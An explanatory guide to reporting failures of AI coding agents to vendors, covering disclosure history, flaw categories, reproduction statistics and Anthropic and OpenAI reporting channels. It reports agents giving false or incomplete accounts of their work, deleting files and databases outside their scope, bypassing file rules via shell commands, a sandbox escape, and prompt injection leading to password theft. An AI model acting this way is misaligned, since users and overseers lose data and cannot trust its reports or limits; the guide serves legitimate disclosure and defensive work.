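# Reporting failures of AI coding tools to their vendors, and naming the products in public

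## How flaw disclosure works, and what AI coding agents change

An AI coding agent is a program that reads a software project, runs commands and edits files for a user, with or without asking for approval at each step. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Attackers can exploit some of these agents' failures. Other failures involve no attacker, as when an agent deletes the wrong files or reports that the tests passed when it never ran them. Disclosure is the process by which the person who finds a failure (the finder) tells the company that supplies the tool (the vendor) and eventually the public. People in computer security have argued over how to do this for almost forty years, and most of today's customs come from those arguments. Those customs were developed for ordinary software and only partly fit coding agents.

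### The layers of a coding agent

A coding agent has three layers. The model is the trained AI system, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open or change files by itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It sends the model the user's request and the relevant files, turns the model's output into actions, and enforces permissions. The third layer is the user's settings, such as which commands may run without approval and which folders the agent can reach.

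Suppose an agent wipes a folder outside the project it was working on. The model produced the command, the harness ran it, and the user may have switched approvals off. If the vendor promised that the harness would keep the agent inside the project, the harness is at fault whatever the model wrote. If the user had turned off a protection that the vendor clearly documented, the vendor can reasonably dispute the blame. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, make roughly the same distinction between insecure default settings, which should normally count as vulnerabilities, and well-documented changes made by an authorised user, which should not.

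A model's name alone does not identify what failed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common AI flaw-reporting form, gives the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and which people reach through Anthropic's website, a programming interface, or other companies' products such as Cursor. At a forum on AI-assisted bug hunting that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Deana O'Meara of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that results depend heavily on the harness, the context and the workflow, as well as the model.

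### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

The broadest term is *flaw*. Longpre and colleagues define it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A harness that lets the agent write outside the project folder, contrary to the vendor's documentation, has a flaw, whether or not it has harmed anyone. An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

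Their definitions of *hazard* and *vulnerability* are less helpful because both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first term, while security professionals use the second for threats to software. The reporting form makes the distinction clearer by sorting reports into four types with two yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, and could someone with bad intent use it? The examples below are invented.

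| Harm already? | Usable by an attacker? | Type of report | Example from a coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Hazard | The agent sometimes reports passing tests that it never ran; nobody has yet relied on such a report. |
| No | Yes | Vulnerability | The agent obeys instructions hidden in a file that it reads; nobody has yet planted any. |
| Yes | No | Real-world incident | The agent deletes a user's database while tidying up a project. |
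| Yes | Yes | Security incident | An attacker plants instructions in a file, and the agent sends out a password. |

Security researchers call planting such instructions *prompt injection*. If the agent acts harmfully or deceptively in ordinary use, with no attacker, that is a *behavioural failure*. The failure is a hazard until it hurts someone, after which it is an incident.

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability much as *FLARE-AI* defines a flaw, except that the behaviour must violate a *security* policy, and behaviour with no security impact should not count. The false test report would be hard to fit under that definition. The deleted database is a closer call. The rules list a decrease in a target's availability as a security impact, but the definition also refers to weaknesses that someone can exploit, and nobody exploited anything here. A serious behavioural failure may therefore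 have no obvious place in the security disclosure process.

### From private reports to coordinated disclosure

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), based at Carnegie Mellon University, has carried reports between finders and vendors since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Early results were mixed. Vixie (1994), defending CERT against its critics in *Re: Pro Disclosure*, wrote that in a typical case attackers find a hole and use it, somebody notices and tells CERT, CERT tells the vendors, and "some vendors get a binary patch together; others ignore it". Adam Shostack, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, recalled an acquaintance whose report sat with CERT and the computer maker Sun for two years in the early 1990s, despite ample evidence that attackers were using the flaw. His account is second-hand, but stories like it turned people against private reporting.

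The alternative was full disclosure, which meant publishing the details whether or not the vendor had fixed anything. Its main venue was Bugtraq, a public mailing list that carried more than 19,000 messages between November 1993 and the end of 2000, according to the computer scientist Spafford (2000). In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) says that researchers first sent details to companies privately and were ignored. Researchers then announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, and companies called it "theoretical". Companies fixed the flaws only after researchers published everything. Schneier attributes this to economics. A vulnerability hurts users far more than the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a public-relations problem and acts when the publicity gets bad enough. The hacker group L0pht had already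 mocked vendors' use of the word "theoretical" with its slogan, "making the theoretical practical since 1992", which is reproduced in ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*.

A second argument for publishing applied even when vendors were diligent. A 1999 article from the computing association USENIX pointed out that private reporting assumes the honest finder discovered the flaw first. Attackers had often known about the same flaw for months or even years.

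Spafford disagreed, arguing that by 2000 vendors no longer fixed flaws only under full disclosure, that most users could do nothing with the details, and that nobody needed to publish working attack code to get a fix. A case soon emerged that supported his view. *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a timeline by the security company Duo, describes how the researcher David Litchfield demonstrated attack code for a Microsoft database product at a conference. Litchfield later realised that the code might have served as a template for Slammer, a worm that hit 75,000 victims within minutes, and began to question the value of publishing sample code.

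The two camps had no agreed idea of fair notice. One group of researchers had written a policy in 1999, but the best-known early rules came from *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, a short post to Bugtraq on 12 June by a hacker who signed as rain forest puppy (2000). Vendors kept complaining that nobody had given them a chance, or appealing to an unwritten standard for how many days' notice they should get. So rain forest puppy wrote a standard down, applied it only to their own disclosures, and invited others to copy it.

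Under the *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, the vendor has five working days to answer the finder's first email, and an automatic reply does not count. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder should publish. If the vendor does answer, it must send a status update at least every five working days, and the finder should help reproduce the problem and be willing to wait when the vendor gives good reasons. The five-day limit applies to communication, though people often misread it as a deadline for the fix. A vendor that stays in contact can take whatever time is fair. In return, the finder gets credit, but the policy strongly discourages payment because a request for money could look like extortion.

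This is an early form of what security people now call coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, both keep quiet for a period (the embargo), and publication follows a fix or an agreed or announced date. Vendors at first preferred the name "responsible disclosure"; Microsoft dropped the loaded adjective in 2010. Schneier accepted the compromise but argued that it works only as long as full disclosure remains a threat. Fixed publication deadlines later made that threat explicit.

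### Who handles a report

A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays for flaw reports that meet its rules. The rules set the scope, which is the kinds of flaw the vendor will accept, and a scale of rewards. Netscape and Mozilla tried the idea in the 1990s and 2000s, and Google and Meta made it famous in the early 2010s. Many vendors now run their programmes through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which supply the researchers, handle payment and, if the vendor wants, triage the reports.

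*Triage* is the first assessment of whether a report is valid, in scope and serious. Where a platform does this work, the first person to read a finder's report may not work for the vendor. For *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel (2025) interviewed 13 people who manage bounty programmes, who described a flood of irrelevant, duplicate and machine-generated reports. After a report passes triage, the manager has to find out which team owns the faulty component, persuade that team to fix it, and usually negotiate the publication date with the finder. If the finder hears nothing after triage, it may only be because nobody has found the right team yet.

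AI has lengthened the queue of reports waiting for triage. Speakers at the CVE Program's July forum described duplicates, false positives and invented findings in AI-written reports, some so long that a real flaw was hard to spot in them. A finder who reports a real failure now competes with these reports for a triager's attention.

A *coordinator* is a neutral body that carries reports between finders and vendors. According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a coordinator can receive and check a report, bring several vendors together, develop workarounds and publish an advisory. Finders turn to one when many vendors are involved, when they disagree with the vendor, or when they have no time to pursue the matter themselves. But coordinators are also short of time, and CERT/CC warns that they must choose which cases to take.

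A *CVE number* identifies a vulnerability so that everyone discussing it can be sure they mean the same one. The non-profit MITRE developed the catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, for this purpose in 1999, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors it. Authorised organisations assign the numbers. The organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor of the affected product, has the first opportunity to assign one. A number makes a vulnerability much harder to lose track of, but it does not rank its urgency or oblige anyone to repair it.

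### What coding agents change

Flaw disclosure assumes that the finder can show the vendor the problem. With ordinary software, the finder can usually do this by writing down the steps. But a model's output varies from run to run, and Longpre and colleagues note that models have no clear line between an exploited and a non-exploited state. Suppose an agent mishandles a certain request in 2% of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is 0.98^*n*. A triager who tries the request ten times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and even fifty tries leave a 36% chance. Closing the report as "not reproducible" after those tries would be reasonable for ordinary software, but here it would be a mistake. For the same reason, ten clean runs after a fix are weak evidence that the fix worked.

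The product may also change while the finder and the vendor are corresponding. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can alter it without any release that users would notice. Longpre and colleagues observe that versions of online services are often invisible to users, and that a problem may be impossible to reproduce once the company has fixed it. When a failure stops appearing, a finder may not know whether the vendor repaired it, the model changed for some other reason, or the last few runs happened to succeed. Hosting also has a benefit, because a repair on the company's servers can reach every user at once. With installed software, including a harness on the user's own machine, attackers who read a published advisory can exploit the flaw before users update.

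It can also be unclear which company should fix a flaw. Someone who uses Claude inside Cursor has a contract with one company but uses a model from another. If the agent obeys instructions planted in a file, the model's developer might train the model to resist them, and the tool's vendor might make the harness block the resulting action. Either could reasonably expect the other to act. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, yet most reporting forms collect little more than the model's name.

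The largest change is to the case for secrecy. CERT/CC's reason for keeping a vulnerability quiet is that publicizing it before a remedy exists can give adversaries an advantage. A purely behavioural failure involves no adversary. A user who learns that an agent sometimes deletes files outside the project can make a backup or switch approvals back on the same day, without a patch. Secrecy also doesn't prevent the failure, because users run into it during ordinary work. The 1999 objection that somebody else has probably found the flaw already is therefore stronger here than it was for software vulnerabilities, which people generally had to look for.

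Such failures may still need private notice. The question on the *FLARE-AI* form is whether someone with bad intent *could* use the flaw. An agent that deletes files after misreading an honest instruction might also delete them after reading one planted by an attacker, and the finder cannot always tell whether it would. Finders also make mistakes, and the commentary to RFPolicy warned them in 2000 that without the vendor's help in confirming a problem, they might publish a false one. These are reasons to tell the vendor first, but they do little to justify a long embargo when users could be protecting themselves in the meantime.

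## Identifying the kind of failure and gathering evidence

Before writing to the vendor, a finder has to work out what kind of failure this is and collect evidence that will convince a triager who wasn't there. The first thing to check is whether the agent was responsible. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compared 253 public reports of agent incidents with the most detailed sources they could open. They had to correct 76 of them, usually a number, a date or a model name, and the sources contradicted two. One of those two was a headline claim that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

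### Sorting the failure

The answers to the *FLARE-AI* form's two questions, on harm so far and possible misuse, can change as the finder learns more about a failure, such as an agent deleting files outside its project.

If this happens on a test machine with worthless files, and nothing suggests that an outsider could choose which files are lost, it is a hazard. The report should focus on how often it happens and what ordinary request triggers it, because other users will run into it the same way.

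The finder may then discover that text in a project file can influence the deletion. This makes the failure a vulnerability, even though nobody has lost anything. A triager will want to know what an attacker would need to exploit it. Many people can contribute a file to a public project, while an attacker who already controls the user's computer hardly needs the flaw. Longpre and colleagues designed the form so that questions about attackers appear only if the finder answers yes to the second question.

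If a user has lost a real folder, and nobody could plausibly cause the loss on purpose, the case counts as a real-world incident on the form. The report then needs to include what disappeared, whom it affected and whether anyone can get it back. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved some permanent loss.

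A failure is a security incident if the answer to both questions is yes. This label can mislead, because one question is about what has happened and the other is about what could happen. For example, a user might lose a folder by accident and later find that an attacker could cause the same loss. Both answers would be yes, but the finder should say in the description that no attack took place.

How the finder came across the failure is a fair guide to its type. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker and two were prompt injection. Of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products, 76 were prompt injection. So a user who has just lost data has probably had an accident, while someone who went looking for flaws has probably found a vulnerability. These counts come from public reports, so they don't show how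 common accidents or vulnerabilities are in everyday use. A finder who can't answer the second question should assume the answer is yes until the vendor has investigated.

### Finding the layer at fault

A failure may have more than one cause. Zhong and colleagues counted the model as a cause in 168 of their 290 reports, the harness in 218, and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105, an average of 1.7 causes per report. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", a symbol that also stands for the user's home directory. The model wrote a command that deleted the home directory instead, and the harness ran it.

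The finder can still learn a lot by repeating the failure, then changing one thing at a time. Each comparison needs several runs, for the reasons given in the worked example below.

| Change | If the failure stops | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Another model in the same tool | The first model's choices contribute, though the harness may still lack a barrier | Suspect the harness or the task |
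| The same model in another tool | The first tool's harness contributes | Suspect the model or the task |
| An older or newer version of the tool | Something that changed between the versions matters | The flaw is older, or lies elsewhere |
| Default settings | The user's configuration contributes | The vendor's defaults allow the failure |
| The same task without the suspected trigger | The trigger contributes | Something else causes it |

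A fault in the harness can look like a fault in the model. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products; the API was unaffected. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning, and another told the model to keep its answers short. The third contained a bug. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness discarded Claude's earlier reasoning on every later turn instead of only once, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive.

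A finder who reran the task in a fresh session would have missed that bug. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, partly because an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested external builds. The company credited users who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. A finder should therefore note the version number, how long the session had run, and whether it had been idle.

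Sometimes changing the model or the tool makes no difference. Wang and colleagues ran Codex and Claude Code through ten rebuilt incidents involving destructive actions, three times each, and then ran the same two models in their own simple harness. In one incident, the agent copied iCloud placeholders, which are empty stand-ins for files stored online, and then deleted the originals. The placeholders passed the check the user had asked for, and neither model noticed that they were empty. Both models made this mistake in every run, in the products and in the simple harness. Neither product did any harm in the other nine incidents.

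The last row of the table covers this situation with what Wang and colleagues call a matched control, a copy of the test that lacks only the suspected cause. Without one, the finder cannot tell whether the suspected cause matters or the task would have gone wrong anyway. Wang and colleagues used a matched control when they rebuilt a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. The project's tests used the live database in the rebuilt version and a temporary one in the control. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the rebuilt version and in none of the 15 control sessions.

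Restoring default settings can be difficult. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, settings managed by an organisation generally override the user's own, and options typed at launch can override the settings file. Someone on a work laptop may never have used the tool with its defaults. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide suggests starting a session in an empty folder with a fresh configuration and checking whether the problem still occurs.

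Defaults also differ between products. Zhong and colleagues compared the rules that six tools apply when the agent uses a built-in file function outside the project. Claude Code asked the user, Gemini CLI and Copilot in VS Code refused, and Cursor allowed it. Those rules do not cover shell commands, which the agent used to get around them in 77 of the 290 reports. Changing a file outside the project can therefore break one tool's rules and be allowed by another's, so the finder should compare what happened with the documented behavior for that version.

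Who is responsible for a failure can depend on the user's settings. Anthropic's bug bounty rules of May 2026 say that in Claude Code's auto-accept-edits mode, the agent can change any file in the working folder, and that the user is responsible if other software then runs one of those files. A change outside the folder is a different claim, so the report should say exactly where the files were and which mode was on.

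### What to preserve

Public reports usually omit details that someone else would need to reproduce the failure. Wang and colleagues found that they seldom include the model's version, the earlier conversation or the output the agent saw just before the harmful step. Of 51 rebuilt incidents that current models did not reproduce at first, 11 needed a product detail missing from the report, and 12 were never reproduced. Seven of those 12 were destructive actions or cloud operations whose reports described the harmful command but little of the session that led to it.

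A finder should keep:

- the tool's name and exact version, the model's name and version, and the access route (the vendor's own program, an editor extension, a programming interface or another company's product);
- the date, time and time zone, the operating system, and the session identifier, which may let the vendor find its own logs;
- the settings, including the approval mode, launch options, extensions, instruction files and anything an employer controls;
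- the full transcript from the first message, including any point at which the tool shortened the conversation to save space, since in 28 of Zhong and colleagues' reports an instruction from the user dropped out in this way;
- every command the agent ran, with its output;
- the state of the files before and after, including files outside the project.

The transcript is the most urgent item to save, because Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. Transcripts are stored in plain text, and according to Anthropic's documentation, if the agent reads a file of passwords, they end up in the transcript. The finder should keep one untouched copy, send the vendor another with the secrets blanked out, and change any password that appears in the original.

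Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, is nearly useless for documenting a deletion outside the project. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git misses files outside the project folder and files the user has told it to ignore, and that it keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete. A better record is a list of every file the agent could reach, with its size and checksum (a short code computed from the contents), made before and after each run. A short script can then compare the lists to detect the failure, so the count of failures doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

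### The agent's own explanation

Asking the agent why it did something, which is many people's first reaction, produces only weak evidence, even when the agent confesses. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a model's account of its own answer is a separate computation that runs after the answer exists. This computation may not draw on whatever produced the answer, and may just construct a plausible story. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' study explained that it gets "focused on solving the problem" and skips checking the rules. That may be true, but the same explanation would fit almost any broken rule.

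Agents' accounts of what they did are also unreliable, though this should be easier to report than why they did it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Some of these claims could be minor, such as a wrong count of files. Wang and colleagues looked only at sessions in which the agent had done harm. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

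Omission is the more common problem, and much of it is innocent. Across 5,115 sessions, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that the agent's closing report mentioned an average of 9.4% of its actions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report contained four claims, so most actions had to go unmentioned. Omission is more serious when the work is incomplete. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

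The explanation can still suggest what to test. If the agent says it mistook a folder for a temporary cache, the finder can rename the folder and run the task again. Wang and colleagues similarly took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the first harmful step in each, changed one thing and let the same model choose again. In 53 sessions, a warning about the danger at least halved the rate of harm, whether it came early or just before the step, which suggests that the agent had not seen the danger. In 42 others, even a warning just before the step did not halve the rate. An agent from either group might apologise for not having noticed the danger, so only a rerun can distinguish the two cases.

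### Reproducing the failure safely

The finder should recreate the situation on a disposable virtual machine or in a container (an isolated environment on the same computer), using invented files, dummy passwords and their own account. The test machine should be able to connect to the model's service and nothing else. Marker files placed where the agent should not go will show whether it went there. Wang and colleagues used invented data throughout, but for deletions they kept a real command shell inside the container, because an imitation would have hidden how the commands interpret file paths.

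The copy should also not tempt the agent more than the original did. Wang and colleagues rejected any rebuilt incident that added a rule, a hint or time pressure missing from the original report, because any of these could change the agent's decision. They also avoided naming a tool after the failure, since a name like "delete production database" would have revealed the test.

A test can still reach someone else's data, particularly when the flaw is in a hosted service. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks researchers to do only what is needed to prove the flaw, to stay out of other people's accounts, and to avoid destroying or keeping data. Researchers who come across data by accident should say so in the report. These rules are sensible for any vendor's product. Seeing one file that belongs to someone else is enough to show that the access control failed. Opening more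 would add little evidence and increase the legal risk.

### A worked example

The following case is invented. A user asks Tool T, version 4.2, to free disk space by clearing old build files. The project's settings specify a shared build folder beside the project, where another project also keeps its work. The agent empties the folder, and the user loses a week's work. According to the documentation for version 4.2, the tool will ask before changing anything outside the project. Such a failure is plausible, since *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents tested on file-management tasks modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases.

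Harm has happened, so the answer to the first question is yes. Anyone who can edit the project's settings might be able to choose which folder the agent empties. The finder has not tested this, but treats the answer to the second question as yes and keeps the matter private for now.

The finder rebuilds the project in a container with invented files and default settings, and decides in advance to do 20 runs, each from a fresh copy. Files outside the project disappear in 15 of them. When the build folder is inside the project, the agent deletes nothing outside it in 20 runs. Another model in the same tool fails in 13 of 20 runs, so the original model is not the whole explanation. Version 4.1 with the original model loses no outside files in 20 runs. The transcripts show that the agent issues the same kind of command in 16 of those runs, and each time the tool stops and asks for approval. The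 model makes a poor choice in both versions, but the harness seems to have stopped asking for approval in 4.2.

If a tool fails in 15 of 20 runs, the observed failure rate is 75%, but another 20 runs would probably give a different number. An exact 95% interval, the range of true rates that the result does not rule out, runs from about 51% to about 91%. At the lower rate, 15 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate, 15 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

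A failure rate of 50% is a useful benchmark because OpenAI (2026) requires that level of reproducibility for some prompt-injection reports, although this example has no attacker. If the true rate were exactly 50%, each run would be like a fair coin toss. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, 21,700 (2.1%) contain 15 or more heads. That is below the 2.5% cut-off, so 15 failures rule out a rate of 50%, but 14 would not.

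Twelve failures in 20 runs would not show whether the true failure rate is above half. A fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 36% to 81%. More runs would narrow the interval, but slowly. Even with 60 failures in 100 runs, the lower limit would be 49.7%.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, that nothing changes between them, and that the finder fixed the number of runs beforehand. Stopping as soon as the failure count looks high will exaggerate the rate, and so will trying five wordings of the request and reporting only the worst. A finder who has searched for a bad wording should settle on it, restart the count and report every run.

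The vendor then issues a fix, and the finder sees no failures in 20 new runs. Something has clearly changed, because even at the old lower limit of 51%, the chance of 20 clean runs is less than one in a million. But the rate may not be zero. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, since the finder now only needs to know how high the rate could still be. An agent that deletes the wrong files in one of every eight attempts (12.5%) could pass this test.

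To bring the bound under 5%, the finder needs enough clean runs, *n*, that 0.95^*n* is no more than 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.95 gives 58.4, so the finder needs 59 clean runs. If one run fails, the finder needs 93 runs in total. Wang and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which puts the bound at about 20% after 15 clean runs and 11% after 30, so a report should state its method as well as the result.

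The transcripts are also needed to count how many runs tested the fix. If the agent tried to delete outside files in only 16 of the 20 runs after the fix, the other four did not test the repaired barrier.

### Writing the report

Anthropic asks that each report cover one vulnerability and give its type, severity, steps to reproduce, likely impact and any plans for publication. Vendors and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that publication plans are critical for deciding what to handle first, but only two of the 12 reporting forms they surveyed asked about them, so finders should include their plans even when the form doesn't ask.

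The cause is different. Outsiders often can't know it, so the report should present it as a best guess. A finder who uses AI to draft the report should check every claim in it, because Anthropic's bounty rules allow the company to close false or merely theoretical AI-written reports. For the invented case, the first report might read:

> **Tool T 4.2 empties a folder outside the project without asking**
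>
> This failure was first seen on 12 November 2026 in Tool T 4.2 desktop with Model M 3.1, on Linux with default settings. Asked to clear old build files, the agent emptied a shared folder beside the project. According to the 4.2 documentation, the tool should ask for approval before any change outside the project. One user lost a week's work. No attacker was involved, but someone who can edit project settings might be able to choose the folder (untested). The failure occurred in 15 of 20 runs (exact 95% interval 51–91%), and in 0 of 20 with the folder inside the project. The likely cause is the harness. Version 4.1 asked for approval each time. I have attached the session ID, a test project with invented files, the steps, all transcripts, and file lists from before and after. I plan to publish an account after the fix, on a date to agree with you. Nobody else has this report yet.

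## Choosing whom to tell: vendors' reporting channels and what they accept

Large vendors run several reporting channels with different rules, and a triager may close a report of a real failure because the finder sent it to the wrong one. Other vendors have no channel. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the policies of 264 AI companies up to August 2025 and found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 of them (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% took reports without paying for them, and the remaining 21 companies gave little more than a contact address.

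Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and they were most willing to accept flaws that resembled ordinary security holes. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten companies accepted prompt injection and four refused it. Only three accepted jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and eight refused them. One accepted hallucinations, in which a model makes something up, and six refused them. An agent's false claim that the tests passed looks most like a hallucination, so most of these companies would probably reject a report of it.

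If a vendor's channel is hard to find, the finder can repeat the search that Piao and colleagues made. They looked for a security.txt file (a standard file listing a website's security contact), checked HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, searched the web, and compared the results with the company's own site. The last step matters because the rules change often. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025.

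### Anthropic's channels

The table below compares the main reporting channels at Anthropic and OpenAI, based mostly on the companies' own pages. The figures for OpenAI's maximum rewards come from Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

| Channel | Accepts | Excludes | First reply | Pay |
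|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bug bounty | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, including Claude Code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations, denial of service, social engineering | Within 3 business days | Rewards for valid reports; $100 for a documentation change |
| Anthropic safety email | Safety issues, jailbreaks and similar concerns | No list | No stated time | None mentioned |
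| Anthropic model-safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Technical vulnerabilities | No stated time | Up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI security bounty | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products | Model behaviour with no separate security impact | Aims for 3 business days | Up to $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Abuse and safety risks, including harmful actions by agents | Jailbreaks, general content-policy bypasses | No stated time | Up to $7,500 |

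Anthropic takes reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code through its bug bounty on HackerOne. It closed its older disclosure programme there in May (Anthropic, 2026). Under its rules of 7 May, the company confirms receipt of a report within three business days. It promises its best efforts to investigate but sets no deadline.

Only the first reproducible report of a flaw earns a reward, and several flaws with the same underlying cause earn a single reward. If a report leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation, the finder may get $100. This could happen often with coding agents, because a vendor can decide that the tool worked as designed and users needed a clearer warning.

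The bounty suits people who look for flaws deliberately better than people who find one by accident. Testers must create their accounts with an email address from HackerOne and attach their HackerOne name to the requests they send. Someone who lost files during ordinary work will have done neither, and may need to reproduce the failure from a new account.

Anthropic also announced in May that it was working on a broad fix for flaws that let commands run without Claude Code's approval prompt. It still welcomes reports of these flaws but will probably close them as duplicates if the fix will cover them. The invented Tool T, which stopped prompting for approval between versions 4.1 and 4.2, has roughly this kind of failure. If Tool T were Claude Code, the comparison between versions would be the most useful part of the report, since it could reveal a case that the fix would miss.

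In auto-accept-edits mode, Anthropic holds the user responsible when other software runs the edited files. This rule doesn't cover deletions outside the working folder, so they are still worth reporting.

Problems with what the model writes are outside the bounty, and Anthropic asks people to email them instead. The bounty rules give the address as modelbugbounty@anthropic.com, but Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives usersafety@anthropic.com. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, also gives the second address and describes it as the one for users of its services. It is therefore the better choice for most finders, who can also copy in the other. The three-day promise applies to vulnerability reports, so the finder should keep a dated copy of the email and not expect an answer by any particular day.

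Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for jailbreaks that work across a wide range of questions about biological threats, so it is of no use for reporting coding failures. Participants must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

### OpenAI's channels

OpenAI runs two bounties on Bugcrowd. The older one covers security vulnerabilities, and OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge those reports within three business days. For a security incident, such as an agent that has just sent a password to an attacker, OpenAI asks people to submit an encrypted report immediately.

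OpenAI's security bounty excludes most model behaviour. In an earlier version of the rules, OpenAI explained that model-safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and sent people to a feedback form. It made an exception for behaviour with a directly verifiable security impact on a product in scope.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened the Safety Bug Bounty for problems that carry a real risk of harm but do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. SecurityWeek lists Codex among the products the programme covers. Staff from the safety and security bounties triage the reports and can move them between the two programmes, so picking the wrong one should do little more than delay the report.

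OpenAI requires that a prompt injection attack work at least 50% of the time, which makes reports and fixes easier to check. At that rate, a triager will soon see the attack work, and if a fix had no effect, five clean runs in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time.

But the rule also excludes attacks that matter. Suppose someone plants an instruction in a public project and it works in 10% of sessions. If 1,000 people each open the project once with their agents, the attack would succeed against about 100 of them on average. The flaw would fail the 50% test, even though many attackers would accept that success rate.

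If an attack's success rate is only just above the threshold, the triager's runs may fall below it. OpenAI's announcement does not specify a number of runs. If the true success rate is 60% and the triager makes ten attempts, there is about a 17% chance that fewer than five will succeed. The finder should send the transcripts of every run and suggest how many runs the triager should make.

OpenAI's safety bounty pays its maximum of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues reported with clear steps for fixing them. The first payments were much smaller. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found two rewards averaging $500 a few days after the launch. Two payments are too few to establish a going rate, but the security bounty's payments had also averaged only $590.95 over the previous three months, despite a maximum of $100,000 at the time. By November, OpenAI had raised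 that maximum to $172,000 with bonuses, about 23 times the maximum for safety reports.

A vendor may acknowledge a report quickly but take weeks to decide whether it is in scope. According to the timeline in Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026), the group told OpenAI on 24 February about a way out of Codex's sandbox, the barrier that confines the code an agent runs. OpenAI acknowledged the report the next day and said on 6 April that it had reproduced the behaviour. On 13 April, 48 days after the report, it rejected the flaw as out of scope for the bug bounty. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it did not want a reward and asked when the flaw would be fixed. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default Codex product surface.

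A bounty's scope determines what the vendor will pay for, and a flaw outside it may still need fixing. A finder who cares only about the fix should say so in the first message. The case is another reason to record the settings, since OpenAI's final answer depended on what was in the default product.

### Accidents under the Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's announcement of its Safety Bug Bounty suggests that the program covers an agent that does damage with no attacker involved. One listed category is an OpenAI agent that "performs some potentially harmful action not listed above", provided that the harm is plausible and material. OpenAI doesn't mention an attacker in that category, though it does in the one for prompt injection. If Codex deleted a customer's database while tidying up a project, the incident would seem to qualify.

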